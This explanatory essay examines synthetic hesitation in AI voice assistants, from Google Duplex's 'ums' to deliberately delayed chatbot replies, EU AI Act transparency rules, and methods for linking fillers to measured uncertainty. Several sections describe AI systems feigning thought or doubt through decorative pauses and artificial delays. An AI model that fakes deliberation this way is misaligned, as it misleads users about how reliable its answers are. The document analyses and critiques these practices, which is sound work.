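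The conference audience cheered, but many others were appalled. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accused Google of "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end" (Montgomery, *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*). The Canary (2018) quoted Thomas King of Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab, who thought Google's experiments seemed designed to deceive because they mainly tested whether people could tell Duplex from a real person. A post on the blog The NESS (2018) accepted Google's statement that it wanted people to feel comfortable, and concluded that deception did not appear to be the purpose.

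In its announcement, Google called transparency important and promised to make the intent of each call clear, but it didn't promise that Duplex would identify itself as a machine. Two days later, the company said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, welcomed the statement but was troubled that Google hadn't included disclosure in the demonstration. The company wouldn't tell Montgomery exactly what it would disclose. One executive suggested that Duplex could introduce itself as the Google assistant calling for a client, and Google later said Duplex would identify itself at the start of a call, according to ITPro's *A look at Duplex, Google's creepy AI chatbot*.

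This dispute was mostly about whether the person answering knew that the caller was a machine. But the hesitations could mislead a receptionist even if Duplex had introduced itself as a machine. If she heard "between 10am and, uh, 12pm", she might think noon was flexible and offer 12.30, when the user had set it as a firm limit.

### Do listeners believe anything because of an "um"?

Perhaps listeners hear a voice's "ums" as part of its style, much like its accent, and don't infer anything about the system from them. An "um" can also hold the floor, reassure a caller that the line hasn't gone dead, or soften a request. Quartz defended Duplex's "umms" by arguing that such sounds help put listeners at ease, and that someone who never used them would seem a bit creepy.

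A more philosophical version of this defence draws on the view of Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, which Danaher describes in *Robot Betrayal*. They hold that a robot's humanlike cues trigger immediate reactions that help people coordinate with it. These reactions don't depend on any belief about what is going on inside the robot, so the cues needn't involve false beliefs. An "um" might work like this if it only makes people pay attention, which is one explanation for why it sped up button presses in Corley and Hartsuiker's experiments.

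However, listeners report hearing doubt in synthetic hesitation, at least when researchers ask them how sure a voice sounds. There is much less evidence that the hesitation changes whether they believe a spoken answer. So the first step of the argument is probably true of some listeners sometimes, but nobody knows how many.

A sound can have a harmless use and still mislead people. If a restaurant seats its first customers by the window because they like the view, passers-by may still conclude that it is busy. Hesitation may also affect users who find it normal. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, who compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and false claims of authority, but often missed or excused tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour, such as flattery.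 The study didn't cover hesitation, but an "um" is at least as ordinary as flattery, so users may overlook it too.

### Is the belief false?

When a system says "hmm" to cover a delay, listeners are right to infer that it is working on a response, but they may be wrong if they also infer that it is uncertain.

A decorative "um" will sometimes come before an answer that the system is unsure of. A listener who hears doubt then has a true belief about that answer, though only by luck, which is a problem for the second step as stated. The step is easier to defend if it concerns the listener's assumption that the voice is more likely to hesitate when the system is unsure, because that assumption is always false for decorative hesitation.

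A deeper objection comes from Danaher, who distinguishes three types of robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot, for example when a medical robot misleads a patient about their health.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have.

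A decorative "um" falls under superficial state deception, because it suggests a doubt or a search that isn't there. The answer "Um, 1869" makes no false claim about the Suez Canal, so it isn't external state deception. But Danaher argues that the superficial type usually isn't deception.

The argument rests on ethical behaviourism, the view that we should judge the ethics of our dealings with a robot by its outward behaviour. We can know that a partner loves us only from what they say and do. If a robot behaves the same way, consistently and across the full range of situations, Danaher thinks we have no better evidence for calling its affection fake. Critics such as Sherry Turkle, who holds that simulated feeling is never feeling, would disagree.

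This defence protects decorative hesitation less than it first appears to. Danaher accepts that a signal is deceptive if it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but one could check by asking it to describe what someone is wearing. One can also check for uncertainty, by repeating a question to see whether the answers vary or by counting errors. Suppose an assistant answers "1869" every time, says it is certain when asked, and still begins half of its replies with "um". Its hesitation conflicts with its other behaviour, so it is deceptive by Danaher's own test.

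Uncertainty is also easier to check than love, because we can measure how often a system's answers are wrong without settling whether machines have feelings. In practice, though, a user who has heard only one reply can't yet see any inconsistency.

Danaher considers hidden state deception more serious. The standard example is a robot that looks away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. A fluent answer from an uncertain system comes close to this, because the fluency hides the uncertainty. An artificial delay can be both types at once, because it suggests that the system is still thinking and conceals that the answer is ready.

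Danaher argues that hiding a state in this way can amount to betrayal in a "thick" relationship, like one between friends, who share a history and owe each other loyalty. A market transaction is a "thin" relationship with fewer duties. If this is right, a companion app that feigned careful thought about a user's divorce would do something worse than a booking line that made the same sounds. Many people will doubt that anyone can have a thick relationship with an app, but Danaher replies that companies that sell their products as friends shouldn't escape the duties of friendship.

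### Does deception require intent?

Philosophers' definitions of deception usually include conditions on what the deceiver believes and intends. If deception requires an intention to produce a false belief, much synthetic hesitation isn't deceptive. When a model picks up its "ums" from recordings, no one may have intended them to convey doubt. OpenAI's sample prompt for a character with "little thinking pauses" is a stronger case for deception because its writer asked for pauses that sound like thought, but the writer may only have wanted a pleasant character.

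Under Danaher's own, looser definition, a robot's signal is deceptive if it violates people's normal expectations of such signals and serves an ulterior end, whether the robot's or someone else's. Wanting customers to use a product more could be enough, because the end doesn't have to be the false belief itself. The definition builds on work by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who count reckless disregard for the truth, or "bullshitting", as a form of deception. Decorative hesitation fits that description rather well, since a designer who scatters "ums" through a script probably isn't trying to convince anyone that the system is unsure, but hasn't considered whether it is.

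Biologists who study animal signals often define deception without reference to intent. On a common definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds to its usual meaning when that meaning doesn't apply, and the sender benefits from the response. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flashes that females of other species use to answer males, and eat the males that approach. This counts as deception whether or not the firefly plans anything. Danaher quotes one biologist, Robert Trivers, who warns that a definition limited to conscious deception misses a much larger category.

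The firefly's trick works because most such flashes come from females of the male's own species. Synthetic hesitation similarly depends on human speech, because people would read nothing into a machine's "um" if human "ums" were meaningless.

On the biological account, the benefit has to come from the receiver's mistake, and this matters a lot for hesitation. A listener who takes an "um" for careful thought may trust the answer more, which suits the company. A listener who takes it for doubt will trust the answer less, and it is hard to see what the company gains. It may gain from a voice that sounds natural, but the listener's mistake about doubt contributes nothing to that. So the account counts hesitation as deceptive mainly when people hear it as thought, or as proof that the speaker is human. Hesitation that people wrongly hear as doubt looks more like bad communication. (There could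 be exceptions, for instance if a voice that sounds modest gets less blame for its errors.)

Shi and colleagues also set intent aside when they apply the term "dark patterns" to manipulative or deceptive behaviour by chatbots. Designers use the term for interfaces that deliberately mislead or pressure users, such as a website that hides its button for cancelling a subscription. Shi and colleagues include unintended behaviour because outsiders often can't tell what a developer intended from what emerged in training. This approach is practical for deciding when users need protection, but leaves open who is to blame. The third step of the argument takes a middle position, since it also covers a designer who benefits from a mistake and could prevent it. A company that had never considered what its "ums" suggest might fairly plead ignorance, but less fairly once researchers have repeatedly shown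 that listeners hear doubt in them.

The media scholar Simone Natale uses a gentler term, "banal deception", for the small illusions built into everyday technology, such as a voice assistant's human name and manner. Users often half know about these illusions and go along with them because they make the technology easier to use. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that speaking machines create to stage magic, where the audience has come to be fooled.

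The comparison with magic fails when users rely on what they hear, although many people who chat with ChatGPT probably do enjoy its manner as they would a magic trick. Audiences don't act on what a trick appears to show, whereas someone who hears an assistant "think" before naming a medicine dose may well take that dose. Going along with an illusion also requires knowing roughly what the illusion is, and a user can know that the voice is artificial but still suppose that it pauses when a question is hard.

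### The dispute over delaying chatbots on purpose

A similar argument arose over text chatbots in 2026. Tan and colleagues found that people thought answers more thoughtful when they had waited longer for them, and suggested that developers of writing assistants and research tools might deliberately slow the tools' replies. They also suggested using the wait. A learning tool, for example, could ask students what they expect the answer to include. This is an example of "positive friction", a small slowdown meant to make people think. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed delays help people tell good advice from bad.

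In the same paper, Tan and colleagues warn that manipulating response speed "sits uneasily between positive friction and potential deception". They worry that novices would trust slow answers too much while experts stayed sceptical, and that even short artificial waits could be risky in healthcare. They recommend letting users see or control timing that designers use to influence how people interpret an answer. They call hesitation or slow pacing that simulates thought "performative deliberation", a term they credit to Shi and colleagues, though it isn't among the eleven patterns in that group's published list. Tan told Washington Square News, New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it was "could just make it slow".

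The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026), in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, acknowledged the warning but called it unethical to trick users with deliberate delays. Elgan argued that researchers who discover that people mistake delay for thought should teach them otherwise, and that developers should make answers as fast as possible.

Elgan's criticism applies to some of the proposals but not others. One test is whether the benefit would survive if the user knew about the delay. A student who saw the message "Your answer is ready. You have seven seconds to guess what it will say" could still learn something from guessing. If the message were "Your answer is ready. We are holding it back so that it seems more thoughtful", the effect would probably vanish. Pacing replies to make them seem deeper therefore depends on a false belief, unlike using a pause for reflection. However, the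 evidence that users benefit from reflecting during a pause was slight, since very few participants said they had made use of the wait.

Elgan also suggested that if response times were more random, people might realize that chatbots don't think as people do. This seems unlikely to work well, because people may misread random pauses for a long time before they notice there is no pattern. Elgan's other suggestion, to answer as fast as possible, doesn't have this problem.

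Deception may sometimes benefit the user. Tan and colleagues draw on a 2013 paper about "benevolent deception" by Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan. In their summary, designers sometimes add deceptive cues to bridge a gap between how a system behaves and what users expect. The 2013 paper analyses these deceptions by motive, means and opportunity. With an artificial delay, the motive might be to make users reflect, the means is control over the timing, and the opportunity is that users can't check how long the system needed. Whether the deception is acceptable depends partly on whether a truthful alternative was available and on how the deception affects long-term trust.

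Voice assistants usually have a truthful alternative. A system that needs two seconds to fetch a timetable can say "One moment", which holds the floor and reassures the caller as well as "Hmm" does, with less suggestion of doubt. An "um" used only to make the voice sound relaxed is harder to replace. Without it, the voice would sound a little less relaxed, and some users would consider that a loss.

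### Telling users what the pauses mean

A company can tell users that a voice is artificial, as Google promised to do for Duplex. This prevents them from thinking they are talking to a person, but they may still hear doubt, since listeners heard doubt in the "uh" of a robot they knew was a robot. The company can also tell users that the voice's pauses carry no information about its answers.

The second kind of notice might read: "This voice says 'um' for style. It does so as often before right answers as before wrong ones." A listener who remembered this would have no reason to trust hesitant answers less than fluent ones. The "um" could still make the voice sound friendly, so a designer who wanted only that would lose little by giving this notice.

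Nobody seems to have tested whether such a notice would change which answers people believe. It might, since listeners discounted a speaker's "uh" when they believed the speaker had object agnosia. A notice would be of limited use to a receptionist who answers a single automated call, and people who read it once in an app's settings might forget it.

A company would also need to check that the notice was true by measuring how often its voice hesitates before right and wrong answers. If the voice hesitated more before wrong answers, the company should tell users that instead.

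### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets out transparency duties that have applied directly since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported the next day that the rules were enforceable across the bloc. The Commission published guidelines on the rules in July, but formal adoption had to wait for translations into all the EU's languages. The guidelines aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

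Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* lists four areas that the duties cover: systems that interact with people; systems that generate synthetic content; emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; and deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The first two matter most for voice assistants. Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the circumstances, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. They must also mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form.

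The first duty would cover a system like Duplex, because a receptionist can't be expected to guess that the caller is a machine. It probably requires little of ChatGPT's voice feature, since people who have opened the app know what they are talking to. Marking audio lets software detect that a voice is synthetic, but it doesn't help a listener understand why the voice paused.

None of the four duties appears to require a company to tell users whether its system's hesitations carry any information. A voice system could announce that it is an AI, include the required marking, say "um" at random before half of its answers, and still seem to comply with Article 50.

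Article 5 of the Act might cover extreme cases. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An "um" before the date of the Suez Canal's opening falls well short of this threshold. A health assistant that feigned careful thought so that patients would follow its advice might come closer, but a regulator would have to show that the pauses changed what patients did.

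## Linking hesitation to measured uncertainty

A designer could make an assistant's "um" informative, though European law may not require this. The system would need to estimate the chance that its answer is wrong and follow a rule for turning that estimate into speech, and the listener would have to interpret the result correctly.

### Estimating the chance of error

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each candidate and then choosing one. An answer of "1869" is more likely to be right if the model gave that token a probability of 95% than if it gave it 40% and spread the rest over other years. Estimating uncertainty this way takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

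To measure the agreement among repeated answers, researchers group them by meaning, so that "1869" and "in 1869" count as the same, and compute the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers with a given meaning. Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0, while seven answers of "1869" and three of "1859" have an entropy of 0.61. One can also ask the model whether its answer is right, or how sure it is.

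Researchers developed these methods for text, but two papers have tested them on models that take in audio. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) tested three open models, and *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) tested four. Most of the questions were multiple-choice questions about recordings of speech, music or everyday sounds. Both papers grade each estimate by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares their results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the MMAU benchmark.

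| Estimate | Kuan and colleagues | Grace and Wang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Token probability | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 0.82 | 0.58 or 0.59, depending on the prompt |

The papers agree that repeated answers are informative. Their results for token probability probably differ because they measured it differently. Kuan and colleagues used the probability of the whole response, which depends partly on phrasing. Grace and Wang told the model to begin with the letter of its chosen option and used the probability of that first token. The difference in self-checking is harder to explain, because one of Grace and Wang's two prompts followed the earlier paper's method. Self-checking also did worse than chance (0.44) in Kuan and colleagues' test of another model on a benchmark about imagined sounds.

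A spoken answer has no option letter. If an assistant says "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", the probability of "The" reveals little about how certain it is of the date. When Grace and Wang removed the answer choices from four benchmarks, the best estimates had an average AUROC of about 0.70, and the most uncertain token in the answer was a better guide than the first token. An assistant that must decide whether to say "um" before its first word would therefore lack some of the evidence. It could instead hesitate just before the doubtful word, as people often do, and say "It opened in, um, 1869".

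Grace and Wang also removed the recordings altogether. The models became more uncertain, as they should, but their uncertainty scores became less useful for identifying errors. A bad phone line removes only some of the sound, but it might also make these scores less reliable when callers need them most.

Agreement among repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, just as hesitation can't reveal one that a person doesn't suspect. Agreement also has to be converted into a chance of error, because an answer that appears seven times out of ten doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being right. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty estimates based on meaning were systematically miscalibrated at the usual settings. Adjusting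 the temperature, a single number that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, made the estimates better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports that models answering Brazilian university entrance exams were right more than 90% of the time when they said they had little uncertainty, and that their accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes research suggesting that models' statements of confidence imitate the writing in their training text. These statements can also conflict with other estimates of uncertainty. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3.1 consistently gave the right answer to a question about how to bring on a sneeze, but hedged it with phrases such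 as "not completely confident".

### Turning the estimate into speech

The simplest rule is a threshold, as in the earlier example of adding an "um" whenever fewer than seven out of ten answers agree. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also describes a system in which a separate network chooses which words a chatbot should use to express doubt.

It is easier to let the language model decide when to hedge, but the results so far are poor. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared how decisive the answers of 16 text models sounded with how consistently the models gave them:

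faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|

Confidence is the degree to which 20 further responses support the answer. Another language model rates the answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1. The average weights every level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored about 0.5 or lower.

One of the prompts that Liu and colleagues tested allowed filler words as a sign of uncertainty. This is the closest thing to a test of uncertainty-linked "ums", though in writing. Across five models, scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.08 compared with a basic request to express uncertainty. This doesn't show that the fillers appeared where the model was uncertain, because a model can raise its score just by hedging more often. By the formula above, a model that sounded half-sure of everything would score 0.75. Liu and colleagues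 also found that decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

A separate program that inserts the "um" might be more reliable than prompting the model to do it. When Grace and Wang gave models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers, accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The experiment didn't test how models say their answers, but it suggests that they can't be relied on to use uncertainty scores well.

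The system could also use the pause to improve its answer. Kuan and colleagues had models reason step by step only when their uncertainty was above a threshold. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU from 71% to 76%, using 41% of the tokens that reasoning about every question required. On another benchmark, where step-by-step reasoning made answers worse, accuracy fell from 59% to 58%. An "um" in such a system would accompany real deliberation. But the system would need a new estimate of its uncertainty before it spoke, since doubt about its first answer might not apply to the revised one.

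### A worked example

Suppose a voice assistant answers 1,000 questions, marks 750 of its answers as sure and 250 as doubtful, and says "um" only before the doubtful ones. It is right on 90% of the sure answers and 50% of the doubtful ones, or 80% overall. The listener from the earlier example, who interprets the assistant as they would a person, now judges roughly correctly how reliable its answers are with and without an "um".

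| Delivery | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right | Listener's belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Um" | 125 | 125 | 50% | 62% |
| No "um" | 675 | 75 | 90% | 86% |

The listener's Brier score is 0.134 with this assistant and 0.172 with an equally accurate one that says "um" at random. Someone who ignores the "ums" scores 0.160 with either assistant. A listener who had learned this assistant's true rates would score 0.130, so interpreting its "um" as one would a person's provides most of the possible benefit.

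However, the listener still trusts the doubtful answers 12 points too much. This assistant's "um" is stronger evidence of error than the person's was, because it is four times as common before wrong answers as before right ones, whereas the person's was 2.5 times.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on the stakes. Someone who acts only on answers they are at least 70% sure of would check the 250 hesitant answers and act on the other 750, of which 75 are wrong. With random "ums", the same person would check 260 answers and act on 148 wrong ones. But someone who needs to be only 60% sure would act on every answer, even though half of the hesitant ones are wrong.

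Existing methods can produce an estimate this good, at least for some tasks. This assistant's sorting of answers into sure and doubtful has an AUROC of 0.73, and first-token probability averaged 0.74 in Grace and Wang's multiple-choice tests. Semantic entropy averaged 0.697 on questions without answer choices. At that AUROC, an assistant with the same overall accuracy would be right on about 88% of the answers it marked as sure and 55% of the rest.

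### Forecasts by voice, text and chart

The worked example assumes that listeners act on the doubt they hear. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested how people act on uncertain weather forecasts presented as speech, text or charts.

Participants imagined running a company that salts roads, with a budget of $12,000 for 12 nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and an unsalted road that froze cost $3,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Participants received a small bonus for the money they had left.

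The first experiment had 109 participants. Each format had a plain version and a vaguer one. A synthetic voice read both versions of the spoken forecast. The vaguer version added hedges such as "might", paused for 0.2 seconds before numbers, and delivered the numbers and hedges more slowly and at a slightly lower pitch.

Most decisions were rational in all three formats, but people who heard the forecast took more risks than people who saw a chart. They tended not to salt until the forecast was nearly half a degree Fahrenheit colder than the temperature at which salting became worthwhile. People who read the forecast were in between. Yet people trusted the spoken forecasts most, rating them 9–17% higher than text and 6–14% higher than charts for usefulness, clarity and accuracy. People who read the forecast were less confident in their decisions than people who saw a chart, although they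 decided about equally well. The vaguer versions had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

A second experiment, with 396 participants, tested five degrees of vagueness in each format. The spoken forecasts combined plain or hedged wording with plain or hesitant delivery, and the vaguest also rose in pitch like a question. None of these variations detectably affected listeners' decisions, confidence or trust. Speech no longer led to riskier decisions, but people still trusted it more than charts.

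People in pilot studies had ranked the hesitant delivery as vaguer, so they could hear the difference. It didn't affect decisions, perhaps because the pauses lasted only 0.2 seconds and none of the forecasts contained an "um". Another possible reason is that the forecasts gave the likely temperature and its range in numbers, so listeners had little reason to rely on the tone. The results therefore suggest that hesitant delivery adds little once a speaker has stated the uncertainty outright, but they are only weak evidence about an "um" before a bare date, where the listener has no other cue.

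### Spoken tone and explicit wording

Several experiments have combined a doubtful tone with explicit words. In *It is, uh, very likely?* (2024), 115 people heard phrases such as "very likely" spoken with a rising or falling pitch, with or without an "uh" beforehand. They rated how certain the speaker was and estimated the probability the phrase expressed. The speaker seemed least certain when the phrase had both a rising pitch and an "uh". A rising pitch also moved the estimates towards the middle, making "very likely" sound less likely and "unlikely" sound more likely. The "uh" had weaker effects.

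For *Raising Eyebrows and Raising Pitch* (2025), Spapens, Vromans and colleagues showed 100 people videos of a Dutch speaker using phrases such as "likely". A rising pitch lowered the speaker's perceived certainty by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. It also made listeners disagree more about what the phrases meant, and estimates for "likely" could range from 10% to 85%. A designer who adds a doubtful tone to explicit words may therefore make them less clear.

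In synthetic voices, wording may signal uncertainty more strongly than tone. Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022), in *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach*, cite research in which words such as "well" and "right" conveyed more uncertainty than tone did, and the two together conveyed the most. They argue that voice interfaces should signal that they can make mistakes, as people do, because users may otherwise assume they are competent.

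Expressing doubt clearly doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two experiments that show this. In one, hedges such as "I'm not sure" made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In the other, people were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions were no better overall because they also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about. A driver who hears "Um, 1869" may be in the same position, unable to look up the date or work it out.

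*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds that when a chatbot expresses doubt in words, people's reactions depend heavily on the phrasing. The result of comparing "um" with a single phrase such as "I'm not sure" might therefore not hold for other explicit phrases. None of these experiments compared "um" with explicit wording in a synthetic voice answering factual questions.

### Separating the wait from the doubt

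A designer can use one sound or phrase to fill a wait and another to express doubt.

The system could play a neutral tone while the user waits. The tone shows that the line is still open, and people are unlikely to hear it as doubt or careful thought. But it may seem impersonal. In a virtual-reality experiment by Maslych and colleagues, most participants preferred spoken fillers to a loading icon with a processing sound.

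The system could also say truthfully what it is doing. OpenAI recommends this in its prompting guide for gpt-realtime-2, a voice model that can reason before it speaks. OpenAI calls short spoken updates before a lookup or lengthy reasoning "preambles". It tells developers to prefer sentences such as "I'll check that order now" and to avoid "Hmm..." and "Let me think...". A preamble should describe the action, not the model's internal reasoning, and the model should skip it if it can answer immediately.

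OpenAI's stated reason is that badly used preambles become filler and make the wait seem longer. The guide doesn't discuss whether "Hmm" misleads people, but following its advice would remove most of the hesitations that suggest doubt or thought. By contrast, OpenAI's guide to GPT-Live includes a sample prompt with instructions for thinking pauses.

A statement such as "I'll check that order now" is also easier to verify than a "hmm", since the developer's records show whether the system checked the order. However, Buell and Norton found that people valued a service more when they could see a list of the work in progress, so even a true report might lead callers to trust the answer more than they should.

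A system can express doubt in a fluent sentence, such as "It was probably 1869, but my sources disagree." Unlike an "um", this wording identifies what is in doubt and why, and it survives in a written transcript. OpenAI's guide to gpt-realtime-2 recommends a similar approach for unclear audio. If a caller's order number is cut off, the model should say that it heard only part of the number and ask for the digits again. If it instead said "um" and guessed, the caller would have to work out which digit was doubtful.

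Hedges such as "I think", like an "um", are reliable signals only when they are based on a good estimate of uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default, and that explicit prompting or further training improved them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite, and a model may copy this habit. If it adds "I think" to every answer, readers can't use the phrase to judge which answers are uncertain.

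Spoken hedges also take time. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) recommends that conversational navigation systems match the strength of their hedges to their uncertainty. But it cautions that repeated warnings could tire users, and that constant talk of uncertainty could erode trust in reliable directions.

### Vagueness, variation and appeal

Linked hesitation is vague, but so are ordinary words for uncertainty. The listener can't tell from an "um" whether the chance of error is 20% or 50%. Similarly, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. If precision matters, the system should give a number or a reason. An "um" may be enough for a pub-quiz question, where a vague half-second warning is better than none.

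Another objection is that hesitation means different things to different people, which averages can hide. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* found that Americans' estimates for phrases about probability were only about 1.03 times as high as British people's. Individuals disagree far more, and a voice assistant talks to individuals. Using the same hesitations in another language is harder still, because fillers differ between languages and listeners may have different expectations about when people use them. The vocal pattern that Goupil and colleagues found influenced listeners across languages, so tone may carry over better than particular fillers. But listeners also heard that pattern as a sign of dishonesty, so a system that used it to express real doubt could seem dishonest.

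A more serious worry is that companies will adjust the hesitation to make the voice more appealing. Suppose a designer likes the relaxed sound of the assistant in the worked example and adds "ums" at random to a fifth of its sure answers. The number of hesitant answers rises from 250 to 400, and the share of them that are right rises from 50% to 65%. A listener who checks every hesitant answer now has to check 150 more to find only 15 more errors.

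The designer might instead remove the "um" from half of the doubtful answers to make the assistant sound more confident. The number of wrong answers without an "um" would then rise from 75 to about 138. In either case, users might prefer the new voice, and a company that measured only their preferences would count the change as a success.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method for training a model to express confidence. A simulated listener accepts or rejects each answer, and the model learns to express confidence in a way that leads this listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A developer could train hesitation the same way, rather than for its appeal, though real listeners may not behave like the simulated one.

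Even an accurate signal of uncertainty could make people careless. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a text model's uncertainty to people making decisions. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens led people to agree with the AI more often, without making them better at spotting its errors. When the display instead marked the uncertainty of relations in the answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. If people similarly learned to skip checking when a voice sounds fluent, they would miss the 75 wrong answers in the worked example that come without an "um".

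### Testing the link

A designer can first test, without any listeners, whether an assistant hesitates more when it is wrong. The assistant answers questions with known answers, and the designer compares the error rate of answers that contain an "um" with that of answers that don't. Estimating the accuracy of hesitant answers to within five percentage points takes about 385 of them, or 1,540 questions if the assistant hesitates on a quarter.

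The designer should break the results down by topic, because if an "um" only marks hard subjects, listeners learn little from it that they couldn't guess. The test should also include questions that have no answer. Kuan and colleagues found that the best method of estimating uncertainty varied more from model to model on such questions than on ordinary ones. The designer would need to repeat the test after any change to the model, the voice or the language, because each could break the link between hesitation and uncertainty.

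The next step is to find out whether listeners benefit. Four groups could hear the same answers in the same voice:

- without hesitation
- with an "um" before the doubtful answers
- with equally many "ums" placed at random
- with the doubt put into words.

As in the tests proposed earlier, participants would say how strongly they believe each answer and could look it up, here at a small cost. Both groups hear "ums" equally often, so comparing linked with random ones shows whether listeners gain from the information. The designer should compare how often people accept right and wrong answers, because if they accepted both less often, the "ums" would only have made them more suspicious.

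Some participants should get no feedback on whether the answers were right, as is usual in everyday use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that feedback matters. On its final questions, an assistant always argued for a wrong answer, and participants came to agree with it 29% of the time. For participants without feedback, the assistant's earlier helpfulness made no difference. If people can't tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one without feedback, they may also not notice when an assistant's "ums" become informative. Linked hesitation would then have to work with the expectations people bring from human conversation.
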